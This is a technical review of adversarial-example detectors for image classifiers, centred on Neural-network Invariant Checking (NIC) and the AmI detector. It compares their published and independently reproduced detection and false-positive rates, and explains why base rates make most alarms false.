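| Ordinary digit 0 | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| Adversarial, unusual values | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 11, 9, 10 |
| Adversarial, unusual provenance | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |

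The third row resembles neither digit at either layer. In the last row, layer 1 resembles a 1 and layer 2 resembles a 0. Each layer looks ordinary on its own, so a detector that examined one layer at a time would miss the odd combination.

Nobody can write these checks by hand, because nobody knows which activations a correct classification requires. NIC learns them from ordinary images, so its invariants are approximate, and inputs can violate them to varying degrees.

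### One-class support vector machines

Learning what is normal from normal examples alone is called one-class classification. NIC uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training points and treats anything outside it as foreign. With the kernel that NIC uses, the score of a point x is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · exp( −γ‖x − sᵢ‖² ) − ρ

The sᵢ are a few of the training points, called support vectors, and their weights αᵢ add up to 1. Training chooses the support vectors, the weights and the offset ρ so that nearly all the training points have a score of at least zero and the region they occupy is as tight as possible. Another setting, ν, caps the share of training points that fall outside the region.

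The sum has the same form as the kernel density estimate, with γ in place of 1/σ², but it usually includes only the training points at the edge of the data. The earlier density example used three training values, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. With γ = 4 (the same as σ = 0.5) and all three values required to lie inside the boundary, the support vectors are 0.9 and 1.2, each with weight 0.5. The sum is 0.85 at both, so ρ is 0.85. An input at 1.1 has a sum of 0.91 and passes, while an input at 1.6 has a sum of 0.33 and fails.

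The detection rate depends heavily on the choice of boundary. On one MNIST network, Ma and colleagues compared this kernel's curved boundary with a polynomial boundary, a straight one and a nearest-neighbour rule. Across fifteen attack settings, the curved boundary detected every adversarial example, while the polynomial one detected 79% to 99%, the straight one 8% to 93% and the nearest-neighbour rule 1% to 26%.

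### Building the detector

For the value invariants, the defender runs the training images through the classifier, records the activations at every hidden layer and fits a one-class SVM to each layer's activations. Ma and colleagues changed the SVM's usual yes-or-no output to a probability that the input belongs with the training data.

For provenance invariants, NIC first summarises each layer, because the joined activations of two neighbouring layers can contain far too many numbers to learn a boundary from directly. One of the networks in the paper has a layer with 802,816 neurons, and two such layers would give 1.6 million numbers per image. To summarise layer l, the defender keeps the classifier's layers up to l, freezes their weights and trains a new softmax layer on top to predict the usual classes. Ma and colleagues call this a derived model, D_l. It is quick to train because only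 one layer is new, and it predicts the class from the features available at that depth.

The provenance invariant for layers l and l + 1 is a one-class SVM fitted to the concatenated outputs D_l(x) and D_{l+1}(x). With ten classes, its input has 20 numbers, whatever the size of the layers.

Ma and colleagues explain the idea with a network that sorts pictures of birds, bats and dogs. An early layer responds to beaks, teeth, fur and wings, and the next layer to broader features such as two wings or four legs. For an ordinary image, the early layer's derived model may predict "bat" and the next layer's "bird", since both animals have two wings. Ordinary images hardly ever produce "dog" followed by "bird", so that pair violates the invariant.

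The provenance invariant summarises each layer as class probabilities, so it can't distinguish different sets of active neurons that produce the same probabilities. It also compares only neighbouring layers, so an image's apparent class could drift far from where it started without violating the invariant for any pair, as long as each step is common among ordinary images.

A classifier with R hidden layers has R value invariants and R − 1 provenance invariants. NIC passes all their probabilities to a final one-class SVM, also trained on ordinary images. According to *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024), NIC classifies an input as adversarial if this SVM's score falls below a threshold.

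Before fitting the invariants, the defender also applies a function g to the activations, typically a random scaling followed by rounding up or down. If g multiplies by 1.3 and rounds down, activations of 2.4 and 2.5 both become 3. Different choices of g give different detectors, and NIC picks among them at random when it runs. Ma and colleagues prefer functions that an attacker can't differentiate, such as this rounding.

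### A patched face

The paper's example is a face-recognition network with 2,622 possible identities. In a Trojan attack, the attacker retrains part of the network so that the network gives any image with a certain patch a chosen label, here the actor A.J. Buckley, but still labels ordinary faces correctly. The table shows the derived models' top predictions at layers 17 and 18.

| Image | Layer 17 | Layer 18 |
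|---|---|---|
| Mark Pellegrino, typical ordinary values | Pellegrino, 0.89 | Pellegrino, 0.90 |
| Mark Pellegrino with the patch | Pellegrino, 0.87 | Buckley, 0.93 |
| Steven Weber with the patch | Weber, 0.72 | Buckley, 0.97 |
| Carmine Giovinazzo with the patch | Giovinazzo, 0.92 | Buckley, 0.97 |

On ordinary images, a confident answer at layer 17 nearly always carries over to layer 18. With the patch, the answer changes to a different person between the two layers, which violates the provenance invariant. The activations at layer 18 are also clear outliers, so they violate the value invariant, though by a smaller margin.

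This case is unusually easy because the patch is visible and the attacker altered the network at a particular layer, so the identity changes all at once. Most adversarial examples don't alter the network and can shift its activations a little at every layer. Ma and colleagues add that NIC can't distinguish a tampered network from one that is merely vulnerable.

### Which invariant catches which attack

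Ma and colleagues tested NIC on thirteen networks, using 100 adversarial examples per attack for each network, made by a zero-knowledge attacker. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for each kind of invariant alone and for the whole detector. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the attack targeting the next class in the list and the second is for the attack targeting the least likely class.

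| Attack | Provenance only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 68%, 63% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepFool | 69% | 78% | 91% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 89%, 89% | 82%, 88% | 96%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 98%, 100% | 63%, 68% | 98%, 100% |
| JSMA | 94%, 100% | 58%, 62% | 94%, 100% |
| Ordinary images (false positives) | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.8% |

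L∞ attacks change nearly every pixel slightly, which shifts many activations in the first layers. Most neurons there are active for any image, so the values change but provenance hardly does. L0 attacks change a few pixels a lot. Too few neurons in each layer react to make its values look unusual, but they activate different neurons in later layers. L2 attacks can have either effect. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where value invariants alone caught 12% to 29% of Carlini-Wagner L0 examples and provenance invariants caught all of them.

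In each of the paper's comparisons, the false positive rate for the whole detector equals the sum of the rates for provenance invariants and value invariants, as 2.6% and 1.2% add up to 3.8% here. This would happen if NIC rejected every input that either kind rejects and the two kinds never wrongly rejected the same ordinary image. Using both kinds for wider coverage therefore adds false alarms, a few on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and many on ImageNet.

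In Ma and colleagues' table, NIC caught every adversarial example on MNIST, with false positive rates of 2.5% to 3.8%. On ImageNet, it caught about 90% or more, but wrongly flagged 7.2% to 14.6% of ordinary photographs, depending on the network. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the images. If one photograph in a thousand were adversarial, a 14.6% false positive rate would make more than 99% of the alarms false.

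NIC also caught every altered image in tests where the attacker darkened or brightened the whole image, covered part of it with a rectangle or added black specks like dirt on a lens. Most earlier detectors had not been tested on these changes. False positive rates in these tests were 2.5% to 3.4% on MNIST and 13.8% to 15.9% on ImageNet. Such changes are often easy to see, so they fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example, but they will occur in images from street cameras.

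The value invariants reuse activations the classifier computes anyway, so NIC's checks run largely in parallel with it. The checks added 3% to 4% to the running time on MNIST, 8% to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 18% to 28% on ImageNet.

### What an outside test found

Aldahdooh and colleagues rebuilt NIC for their 2021 review and tested it with attacks on the classifier that ignored the detector. Their version wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary images on every dataset, more than twice the rate that Ma and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10.

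| Dataset | Average detection, attacks using the classifier's internals | Average detection, attacks using only its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 85.7% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 58.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 100% |

When Aldahdooh and colleagues tested NIC on CIFAR-10, its detection rate for FGSM was 44% with changes of 8/255 per pixel value, 58% with 16/255 and 87% with 32/255. The original paper had reported 100%. The rate for JSMA was 52%, compared with at least 92% in the original, and the rate for Carlini-Wagner L∞ was 62%, compared with 100%. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe their results as largely consistent with the original, but the gap on CIFAR-10 seems too large for that description. They attribute the differences to SVM settings that they hadn't optimised, because NIC takes so long to train.

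Part of the gap probably comes from the attacks, which were all untargeted, whereas Ma and colleagues used targeted versions of JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. Targeted examples need larger changes. Sharma and Chen found the same difference with feature squeezing. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that for several attacks the weakest changes were the hardest to detect, because the resulting activations stay close to those of ordinary images.

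The perfect score on Tiny-ImageNet is suspicious because it held for all 21 attack settings, on a harder dataset than CIFAR-10 and with a classifier that was only 65% accurate. One possible cause is the SVM settings. Aldahdooh and colleagues used γ = 1 for the SVMs fitted to the layers' activations, with up to 5,000 features per layer. With that setting, a training image at a distance of 5 contributes exp(−25), which is almost nothing, so almost any new image would look abnormal, whether adversarial or not. The final SVM had ν = 0.1, which lets about 10% of the images used to fit it fall outside its boundary. If the false positive rate was measured on those same images, it would be about 10% on every dataset, however many new clean images the detector flagged. Borji found this mistake of measuring false positives on the fitting images in one version of the Mahalanobis detector.

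The same review gives NIC its worst rating for training effort, storage and delay, and notes that NIC can't reach a decision until every layer's model has run. *AdvCheck* (2023) also reimplemented NIC as a baseline on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs.

### The adaptive test by NIC's own designers

Ma and colleagues also tested NIC against an attacker with perfect knowledge. The defender used three detectors with different functions g and took a majority vote. The attack extended the untargeted Carlini-Wagner L2 objective to minimise the distances between the altered image and the original in their pixels, their activations at every hidden layer, and the outputs of all the derived models. Because the functions g have no useful gradient, the attack first searched at random for an image that escaped detection, then optimised from there.

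The attack never succeeded when the constant c, which balances distortion against the other terms, was limited to values between 10⁻³ and 10⁶. Without that limit, it succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with mean distortions of 3.98 and 2.76 respectively.

The attack's failure within this range of c is weak evidence of robustness, because c is only a setting in the search and an attacker has no reason to stay within the range. Ma and colleagues took the range from the paper on local intrinsic dimensionality, where the failure of an adaptive attack was also weak evidence that the detector was robust.

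The objective was also harder to meet than necessary, because it required activations close to those of the original image, whereas NIC only checks that activations fit ordinary images in general. Ordinary images of the wrong class have activations that satisfy every invariant. Worse, the derived model at the last hidden layer is almost the same classifier as the network itself, since both apply a single softmax layer to the same features. Keeping its output near the original's therefore works against changing the label. Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density steered the image towards typical features of the wrong class, which suggests a better target. A similar attack on all the layers might need less distortion than 3.98 and 2.76, so these figures are best read as upper limits on the distortion needed.

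Even so, the distortions are large. On CIFAR-10, 2.76 is more than twice the 1.1 needed to evade dropout uncertainty, and amounts to an average change of about 0.05 per pixel value. Ma and colleagues report that many of the images made to evade a single detector were unrecognisable. On MNIST, 3.98 is close to the 3.81 needed to evade kernel density estimation. In their introduction, Ma and colleagues claim a distortion 1.4 times larger on MNIST, apparently compared with the 2.80 that feature squeezing's designers reported for successful attacks. But He and colleagues needed 4.76 to evade an earlier version of feature squeezing on every image, and by that comparison NIC is easier to evade.

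The other half of the argument for NIC is that detectors slow attackers down. On a desktop computer, making an adversarial example took about 1 second without a detector, 420 seconds with one and 1,200 seconds with three. Twenty minutes is an obstacle for an attacker who needs a new image every second, but one who needs a single image can make it before approaching the system. With three detectors, a thousand images would take about two weeks on that computer, or a few hours on a hundred like it.

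Increasing the computation an attack needs does protect other systems. It works for ciphers because each extra bit of the key doubles the attacker's work while barely changing the defender's. Here, going from one detector to three roughly tripled the attacker's time, but the defender also has to train and run three detectors. The attacker's time also depends on how efficient the attack is, and designers testing their own defence have little reason to make the attack fast.

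Rounding the activations, like the rounding in feature squeezing, removes the gradient but not the adversarial examples. The random search at the start of Ma and colleagues' attack found some of them. Ma and colleagues call complete prevention intractable, and their slides describe NIC as "still vulnerable to such adaptive attacks".

A search found no adaptive attack on NIC published by another group. The closest test, by Aldahdooh and colleagues, used high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples made without knowledge of the detector. Examples of this kind had defeated local intrinsic dimensionality, but on CIFAR-10 NIC caught 75% of them with changes of up to 8/255 and 71% with changes of up to 16/255. At the 71% rate, an attacker who submitted five different examples would get at least one past NIC about four times in five, if each had an independent chance of being caught.

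### An earlier detector from the same group

Four of NIC's five authors had proposed another detector, AmI, a few months earlier in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018). AmI also looks inside the network. It applies to face recognition and is based on the idea that the network should recognise a person from features that people can name, such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

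To find the neurons that respond to noses, AmI replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and records which neurons change a lot. It then copies the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons hardly change. Neurons on both lists are "witnesses" for the nose. Each layer has fewer than 20 witnesses per feature, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons. AmI builds a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons, and flags an image if the two versions give different identities. Tao and colleagues reported an average detection rate of 94% across seven attacks, with 9.91% false positives.

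Nicholas Carlini tested this in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (February 2019). Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, made a high-confidence adversarial example for it using only the original network, and checked whether the second version gave the same wrong answer. If it didn't, Carlini tried again with another random identity. The attack succeeded on every image, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.01, and took a median of 25 attempts. The detection rate was therefore 0%, lower than the false positive rate.

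The 94% and the 0% are compatible. If every attempt had the same chance, a median of 25 would imply that about 3% of attempts got through, so AmI would still have stopped about 97% of individual examples. But it couldn't stop an attacker who kept trying. Against a live system, 24 rejected photographs might expose the attacker, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can make all the attempts in private and submit only the successful one.

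Ma, Ye and Mehnaz partly defended AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023). They reran Carlini's code, generated 6,705 examples and got the same 0% detection rate. They then lowered β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses, from its published value of 60 to 5, and AmI detected all the examples it had missed.

This is a poor defence of the detector. Carlini's method had selected those examples for getting past AmI at β = 60, so a fair test at β = 5 would use new examples selected against that setting. A smaller β also distorts the network more. For an activation ten standard deviations above the layer's minimum, AmI multiplies the value by 1.3 at β = 60 and by 2.0 at β = 5, which probably changes the network's answer for a larger number of ordinary faces. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz gave no false positive rate for β = 5.

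They also measured detection rates of 19% and 40% with the published β on two versions of a patch attack, for which Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. They could match the reported results only by choosing a separate β for each attack, with values from 8 to 19. A defender can't do this because they don't know which attack is coming. The approach still attracts interest, and *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) starts from a description of AmI.

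NIC has a better record than AmI because Ma and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on it and reported that the attack succeeded. Most of NIC's results, though, are detection rates against attackers who make one attempt and ignore the detector, and AmI is still a reason to give high rates of that kind less weight.

### Other detectors that compare layers

Several detectors share parts of NIC's design. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe one by Carrara and colleagues that tracks how an image's position relative to reference points changes from layer to layer, on the theory that adversarial examples follow a different path through the network. RAID, by Eniser and colleagues, uses differences in neuron activations between ordinary and adversarial inputs. Its extended version trains a pool of detectors, each on a random selection of neurons, and picks one at random for each input, much as NIC does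 with its functions g. Carrara's detector and RAID both learn from adversarial examples, which NIC does not need. Deep neural rejection, by Sotgiu and colleagues, fits SVMs to the last few layers and combines them with another SVM. Unlike NIC's SVMs, these learn to tell the classes apart, and the detector rejects an input when no class gets a high enough probability.

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) treats the layers as steps that move an image through the space of activations, and checks whether the movement resembles that of ordinary images. Its adaptive tests were more varied than NIC's. One attack treated "detected" as an extra class to avoid, as Carlini and Wagner had done with the inner-layer detector, and another followed their attack on kernel density estimation. A further attack started from the measurements that an adversarial image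 produces, searched for nearby measurements that the detector accepts, and then looked for an image that both produces them and fools the classifier.

Detection fell from almost 100% to 85% at worst. The paper says that adaptive attacks do not easily evade the detector because it is difficult to attack the network and the detector together. That difficulty may be due to the attacks rather than the detector, as it was with local intrinsic dimensionality.

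## How the four detectors compare in the same tests

The original results for kernel density estimation, feature squeezing, MagNet and NIC were measured on different networks, against different attacks and at different false positive rates, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. This table shows how the designs differ.

| | Kernel density | Feature squeezing | MagNet | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
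| Signal | Closeness to training images of the predicted class | Change in the prediction after simplifying the image | Reconstruction error, and change in the prediction after rebuilding | Unusual activations, and unusual changes from one layer to the next |
| Where the signal comes from | Last hidden layer | Softmax output | Image and softmax output | All hidden layers |
| Data needed | Ordinary images, plus adversarial ones in the version with dropout | Ordinary images, only to set the threshold | Ordinary images, to train autoencoders | Ordinary images, to train models for every layer |
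| Changes the classifier? | No | No | Not its weights, but it labels the rebuilt image | No |
| Running cost | Comparison with stored features | One more classification per squeezer | Autoencoder passes and, on CIFAR-10, a second classification | 3% to 28% more time, and slow training |
| Attacks it misses | Smallest L2 changes on CIFAR-10 | FGSM and BIM on colour images, high-confidence attacks | L0 and L1-penalised attacks, slight changes to colour images | Small untargeted changes on CIFAR-10 |
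| Best-known evasion | MNIST, at a distortion of 3.81 (2.05 with no detector) | Every CIFAR-10 image, at 0.60 (early version) | Every CIFAR-10 image, at 0.45, using copies of the defence | 97% of images, at 2.76 on CIFAR-10, by its own designers |

The 2019 NIC paper, a 2021 review and a 2022 benchmark each ran several of these detectors side by side. In all three, the attackers did not know about the detectors.

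### NIC against its rivals

Ma and colleagues compared NIC with feature squeezing, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and a denoiser, a network that cleans an image before the classifier sees it. They used MagNet as the denoiser on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) on ImageNet. Liao and colleagues designed HGD because they thought denoisers trained to reproduce pixels, such as MagNet's, would not scale to large photographs. HGD is trained to make the classifier's output on the denoised image match its output on the original, unperturbed image, so leftover noise is penalized only if it changes the classifier's output.

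On MNIST, NIC caught every adversarial example at a 3.7% false positive rate. Feature squeezing caught 91% to 100%, LID 91% to 97% and MagNet 84% to 100%, with false positive rates of 4.0% to 5.1%. The table shows the results for the colour datasets. Where an attack had two targets, the rate is for the attack that targeted the next class in the list.

| Dataset | Attack | NIC | MagNet or HGD | LID | Feature squeezing |
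|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 100% | 100% | 94% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100% | 85% | 91% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 91% | 87% | 84% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 96% | 89% | 86% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L0 | 98% | 76% | 90% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 94% | 72% | 92% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | False positives | 3.8% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
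| ImageNet | FGSM | 100% | 97% | 82% | 43% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 100% | 95% | 78% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 99% | 92% | 85% | 98% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 90% | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 92% |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner L0 | 100% | 81% | 79% | 98% |
| ImageNet | False positives | 7.2% | 9.7% | 14.5% | 8.3% |

Feature squeezing has the widest spread, from 21% on FGSM to 100% on Carlini-Wagner L2. The denoisers are weakest on L0 attacks. Ma and colleagues explain that a denoiser may not remove all the noise, and is less likely to remove a change confined to a few pixels. LID doesn't have this weakness on CIFAR-10, but its average falls to 82% on ImageNet.

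NIC's false positive rates in this comparison seem to come from different networks than the ones Ma and colleagues say they used. They name Inception v3 for ImageNet and Carlini and Wagner's network for CIFAR-10, and NIC's detection rates match the paper's main results for those two networks. In the main results, however, the false positive rates of 7.2% and 3.8% are for MobileNet and a DenseNet. The rates are 13.8% for Inception v3 and 4.2% for Carlini and Wagner's network. The difference hardly matters on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it reverses a conclusion, because at 13.8% NIC raises more false alarms than HGD or feature squeezing and about as many as LID.

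All 30 of the feature squeezing detection rates across the three datasets, and all three false positive rates, match those Xu and colleagues had already published. New adversarial examples on other networks would not reproduce 33 numbers so exactly, so Ma and colleagues probably reused the earlier results. This may also explain why the false positive rates listed beside NIC's include those for a DenseNet and a MobileNet, which Xu and colleagues had used.

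NIC also caught every image that Ma and colleagues had brightened or darkened. Feature squeezing caught only 39% to 41% of them, because squeezing can't undo a shift that affects every pixel equally. Feature squeezing caught 67% to 82% of images carrying a Trojan patch. The paper gives two false positive rates for NIC on the ImageNet network VGG19, 2.5% in the comparison and 15.2% elsewhere.

### The 2021 review

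Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors in their review: the combined density and dropout detector, LID, feature squeezing, MagNet, NIC, deep neural rejection, SFAD and NSS, which looks for departures from the usual statistics of natural images. They used the MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet datasets. SFAD was their own, but they had no stake in the four detectors compared here.

Every attack was untargeted, and the attacks fell into three groups by what the attacker knew of the classifier. Some used its gradients, some used only its outputs, and some were made on a substitute network and transferred. The table shows part of the CIFAR-10 results. The FGSM and PGD change sizes are per pixel value, except where marked L2.

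| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Density and dropout | LID | Feature squeezing | MagNet | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 35% | 53% | 29% | 0.7% | 44% |
| FGSM, 32/255 | 0.1% | 94% | 33% | 100% | 87% |
| PGD, L2 of 0.25 | 37% | 31% | 74% | 0.6% | 72% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 54% | 64% | 39% | 57% | 85% |
| JSMA | 59% | 82% | 78% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Average, gradient attacks | 46% | 67% | 44% | 10% | 79% |
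| Average, output-only attacks | 34% | 89% | 48% | 24% | 58% |
| Average, transferred attacks | 26% | 30% | 45% | 14% | not tested |
| False positives | 3.9% | 10.0% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% |

No detector comes close to the 90% or more that the NIC paper reported for NIC on this dataset. The results differ most from the NIC paper's for MagNet, at 10% against 72% to 100%. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested MagNet's detectors without its reformer, which corrects many slightly altered images. They also set its threshold on held-out images, and it wrongly flagged only 0.8% of test images, compared with 6.4% in the NIC paper. The 10% is therefore a fair figure for MagNet's detectors at a low false-alarm rate, but not for the whole defence.

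Feature squeezing's main weakness in both tests was FGSM, with a detection rate of 29% to 35% in the review and 21% in the NIC paper. Its rate for Carlini-Wagner L∞ was 56% in the review but 98% in the NIC paper, probably because the review used the untargeted attack, which Sharma and Chen had also found harder to detect.

Strengthening the PGD attack from a small L2 change to 16/255 per pixel value raised the detection rate from 37% to 99.9% for density and dropout and from 72% to 100% for NIC, but lowered it from 74% to 0.2% for feature squeezing. The stronger attack pushes the image deep into the wrong class, which defeats feature squeezing but makes the activations abnormal enough for the other two methods to detect.

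Density and LID had an advantage in this test, because Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a separate version of each detector for every attack, which a real defender can't do. Even so, the density detector classified every image as ordinary on some Tiny-ImageNet attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.6% of BIM examples at 16/255 made on the classifier itself, but only 0.2% of those made on a substitute, and LID's detection rate fell from 98.6% to 1.3%. The substitute differed from the classifier by little more than one dropout layer, so the detectors had apparently learned what that attack does to one particular network.

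The false positive rates differ by a factor of 13 across the table, so the average detection rates don't give a fair ranking. NIC's average of 79% comes with 10.1% false positives, and feature squeezing's 44% comes with 5.1%. A looser threshold would raise feature squeezing's detection rate, though probably not on strong PGD, where it caught almost nothing.

The review also rates the detectors by training, storage and delay. Feature squeezing needs no training or storage, but classifying the squeezed copies delays the answer. MagNet is in the middle for training and storage and adds a small delay. Density and LID take a long time to train but then add little delay. NIC needs a lot of training and storage and adds a long delay.

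Their overview of published detectors lists the density, dropout, LID and MagNet detectors as known to be evadable, but not feature squeezing or NIC. This was already out of date for feature squeezing, which He and colleagues had evaded in 2017 and Sharma and Chen in 2018.

### Several attacks on the same image

An attacker who can test adversarial images on a copy of the detector needs only one to pass, so an average detection rate over attacks can overstate the protection a detector gives. Suppose the attacker makes four adversarial versions of an image and the detector catches each with a 90% chance, independently of the others. The average detection rate is 90%, but the chance of catching all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

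Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark on this idea in *MEAD*. They attacked every test image in many ways, discarded the attempts that failed to fool the classifier, and grouped the rest by the type and size of the change. A detector gets credit for an image only if it flags every successful attack in the group. They noted that classifiers already had a standard robustness benchmark, RobustBench, but knew of no equivalent for detectors.

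They also varied what the attack tries to achieve. Most attacks make the true label as unlikely as possible. *MEAD* adds three other objectives, two of which push the output probabilities as far as possible from those of the original image. The third maximises the Gini impurity of the output:

G(x′) = 1 − √( Σᵢ F(x′)ᵢ² )

G is 0 when the classifier is certain of one class. With ten classes, its maximum is 0.68, when all the probabilities are 0.1. Maximising G changes the image so that the classifier is as unsure as possible of the label.

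Feature squeezing does poorly against the Gini objective. If an image has probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two classes and its squeezed copy has 0.30 and 0.70, the label has changed, but the L1 score is only 0.42, far below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 in the conference version. For L1-limited changes on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had an ROC-AUC of 0.74 against the Gini objective and 0.93 against each of the other three. When it had to catch attacks from all four, its ROC-AUC was 0.75.

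The table gives the averages under the all-attacks rule. "False positives" is the share of ordinary images that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the attacked images.

| Detector | MNIST, ROC-AUC | MNIST, false positives | CIFAR-10, ROC-AUC | CIFAR-10, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 0.52 | 94% | 0.53 | 95% |
| LID | 0.85 | 41% | 0.64 | 82% |
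| Feature squeezing | 0.73 | 71% | 0.66 | 74% |
| MagNet | 0.93 | 30% | 0.65 | 70% |
| NSS | 0.91 | 29% | 0.72 | 66% |

The density detector has a 95% false positive rate at 95% detection, which is no better than flagging images at random. This is partly because Granese and colleagues trained density, LID and NSS once, on weak PGD examples, and tested them on everything else, whereas the 2021 review had trained density and LID on each attack in turn. MagNet and feature squeezing, which learn only from ordinary images, did about as well as LID on CIFAR-10, so training on one attack helped little against the others.

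*MEAD* leaves out NIC, and its attackers are still unaware of the detector. They make many attempts, but none uses the detector's score. An attack that did should evade detection more often than the figures in the table suggest.

### How many alarms are real

The tests above contain a far higher proportion of adversarial inputs than most working systems probably receive. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a million inputs contain 100 adversarial ones and 999,900 ordinary ones. The best published results on small images are about 98% detection with 4% false positives. A detector with those rates would raise 98 true alarms and 39,996 false ones, so about one alarm in 409 would be real.

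In general, if p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d·p / ( d·p + f·(1 − p) )

Improving d barely helps, because perfect detection would add two true alarms per million inputs and leave the 39,996 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 4% to about 0.0098%, roughly 400 times lower. Testing such a low rate is hard, because at that rate the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would produce only about one false alarm. By a standard statistical rule, a defender needs about 30,000 new ordinary images without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

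Applying the same calculation to the review's average rates for gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 gives:

| Detector | True alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 46 | 39,396 | 0.12% |
| LID | 67 | 99,890 | 0.07% |
| Feature squeezing | 44 | 50,695 | 0.09% |
| MagNet | 10 | 7,699 | 0.13% |
| NIC | 79 | 100,790 | 0.08% |

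MagNet has by far the lowest detection rate, but a larger share of its alarms are real than for any other detector. If a person has to check every alarm, they find slightly more attacks per hour with MagNet than with NIC, although MagNet misses nine out of ten attacks.

Published measures can hide how many false alarms a detector would raise when attacks are rare. *KoALA*, which compares two distance measures, has a precision (the share of flagged images that are adversarial) of 0.96 and a recall (the detection rate) of 0.97 on CIFAR-10. If half of the test images were adversarial, those figures imply a false positive rate of about 4%. At that rate, precision would fall to 0.0024 if only one input in 10,000 were adversarial. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects adversarial inputs from a record of the network's computation, gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate because security systems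 need few false alarms. This is better practice than quoting accuracy, but with one adversarial input in 10,000, a 1% rate still means 9,999 false alarms per million inputs.

False alarms are less of a problem when an operator can group alarms by client. At a 4% false positive rate, an ordinary client who sends 20 images sets off 0.8 alarms on average. The chance of ten or more is around one in a billion if the false alarms are independent, which they may not be if the client's camera has a scratched lens. An attacker whose images the detector catches 98% of the time would quickly stand out. Grouping alarms does not help against an attacker who prepares on a private copy of the model and sends one image.

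### Comparisons since 2025

A search found no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 devoted to detectors. The recent comparisons come from papers that propose a new detector and use the old ones as baselines, so the testers usually want the old ones to do worse.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* has the most detailed re-test of feature squeezing and MagNet. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing distinguished adversarial images from ordinary ones with 86% accuracy for Carlini-Wagner, 83% for AutoAttack (a standard bundle of strong attacks), 74% for PGD and 61% for FGSM, which was already a weakness in earlier tests. MagNet's accuracy was 81% for PGD but 57% for Carlini-Wagner and 45% for FGSM. Guessing would give 50% on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images.

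Some of those baselines look badly set up. With a vision transformer as the classifier, the Mahalanobis detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.65 and 0.67 for all six attacks. A detector that flags every image scores 0.67 when half of them are adversarial. MagNet's F1 was 0.01 or 0.02 for the same attacks, so it detected almost none of the adversarial images. The new detector scored 0.93 to 0.98, but we can learn little about how good it is by comparing it with such weak baselines.

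Its designers also tested the new detector against adaptive attacks, and it still caught 84% to 90% of them, but the attacker did not know a secret key that the detector uses. Their main comparison with the older detectors used attackers unaware of any detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers, against both unaware and fully informed attackers. It calls the unaware attacker "limited knowledge", so a reader has to check the definition before comparing its detection rates with those in other papers.

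Tests in which attackers don't know about the detector expose failures well but don't reliably rank the detectors that pass. In the 2021 review, LID beat the density and dropout detector on CIFAR-10 by 67% to 46%. But attacks had already defeated LID just by raising their confidence, while dropout had held up best of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) comes closer to a fair ranking because it attacks each detector through that detector's own score, with the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, the attacks got past detectors based on the classifier's confidence or features much more often than they got past the paper's own verifier. However, the verifier's designers also ran these attacks, and an attack that suits one kind of score may be a weak test of another.

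## Combining detectors and testing them against an informed attacker

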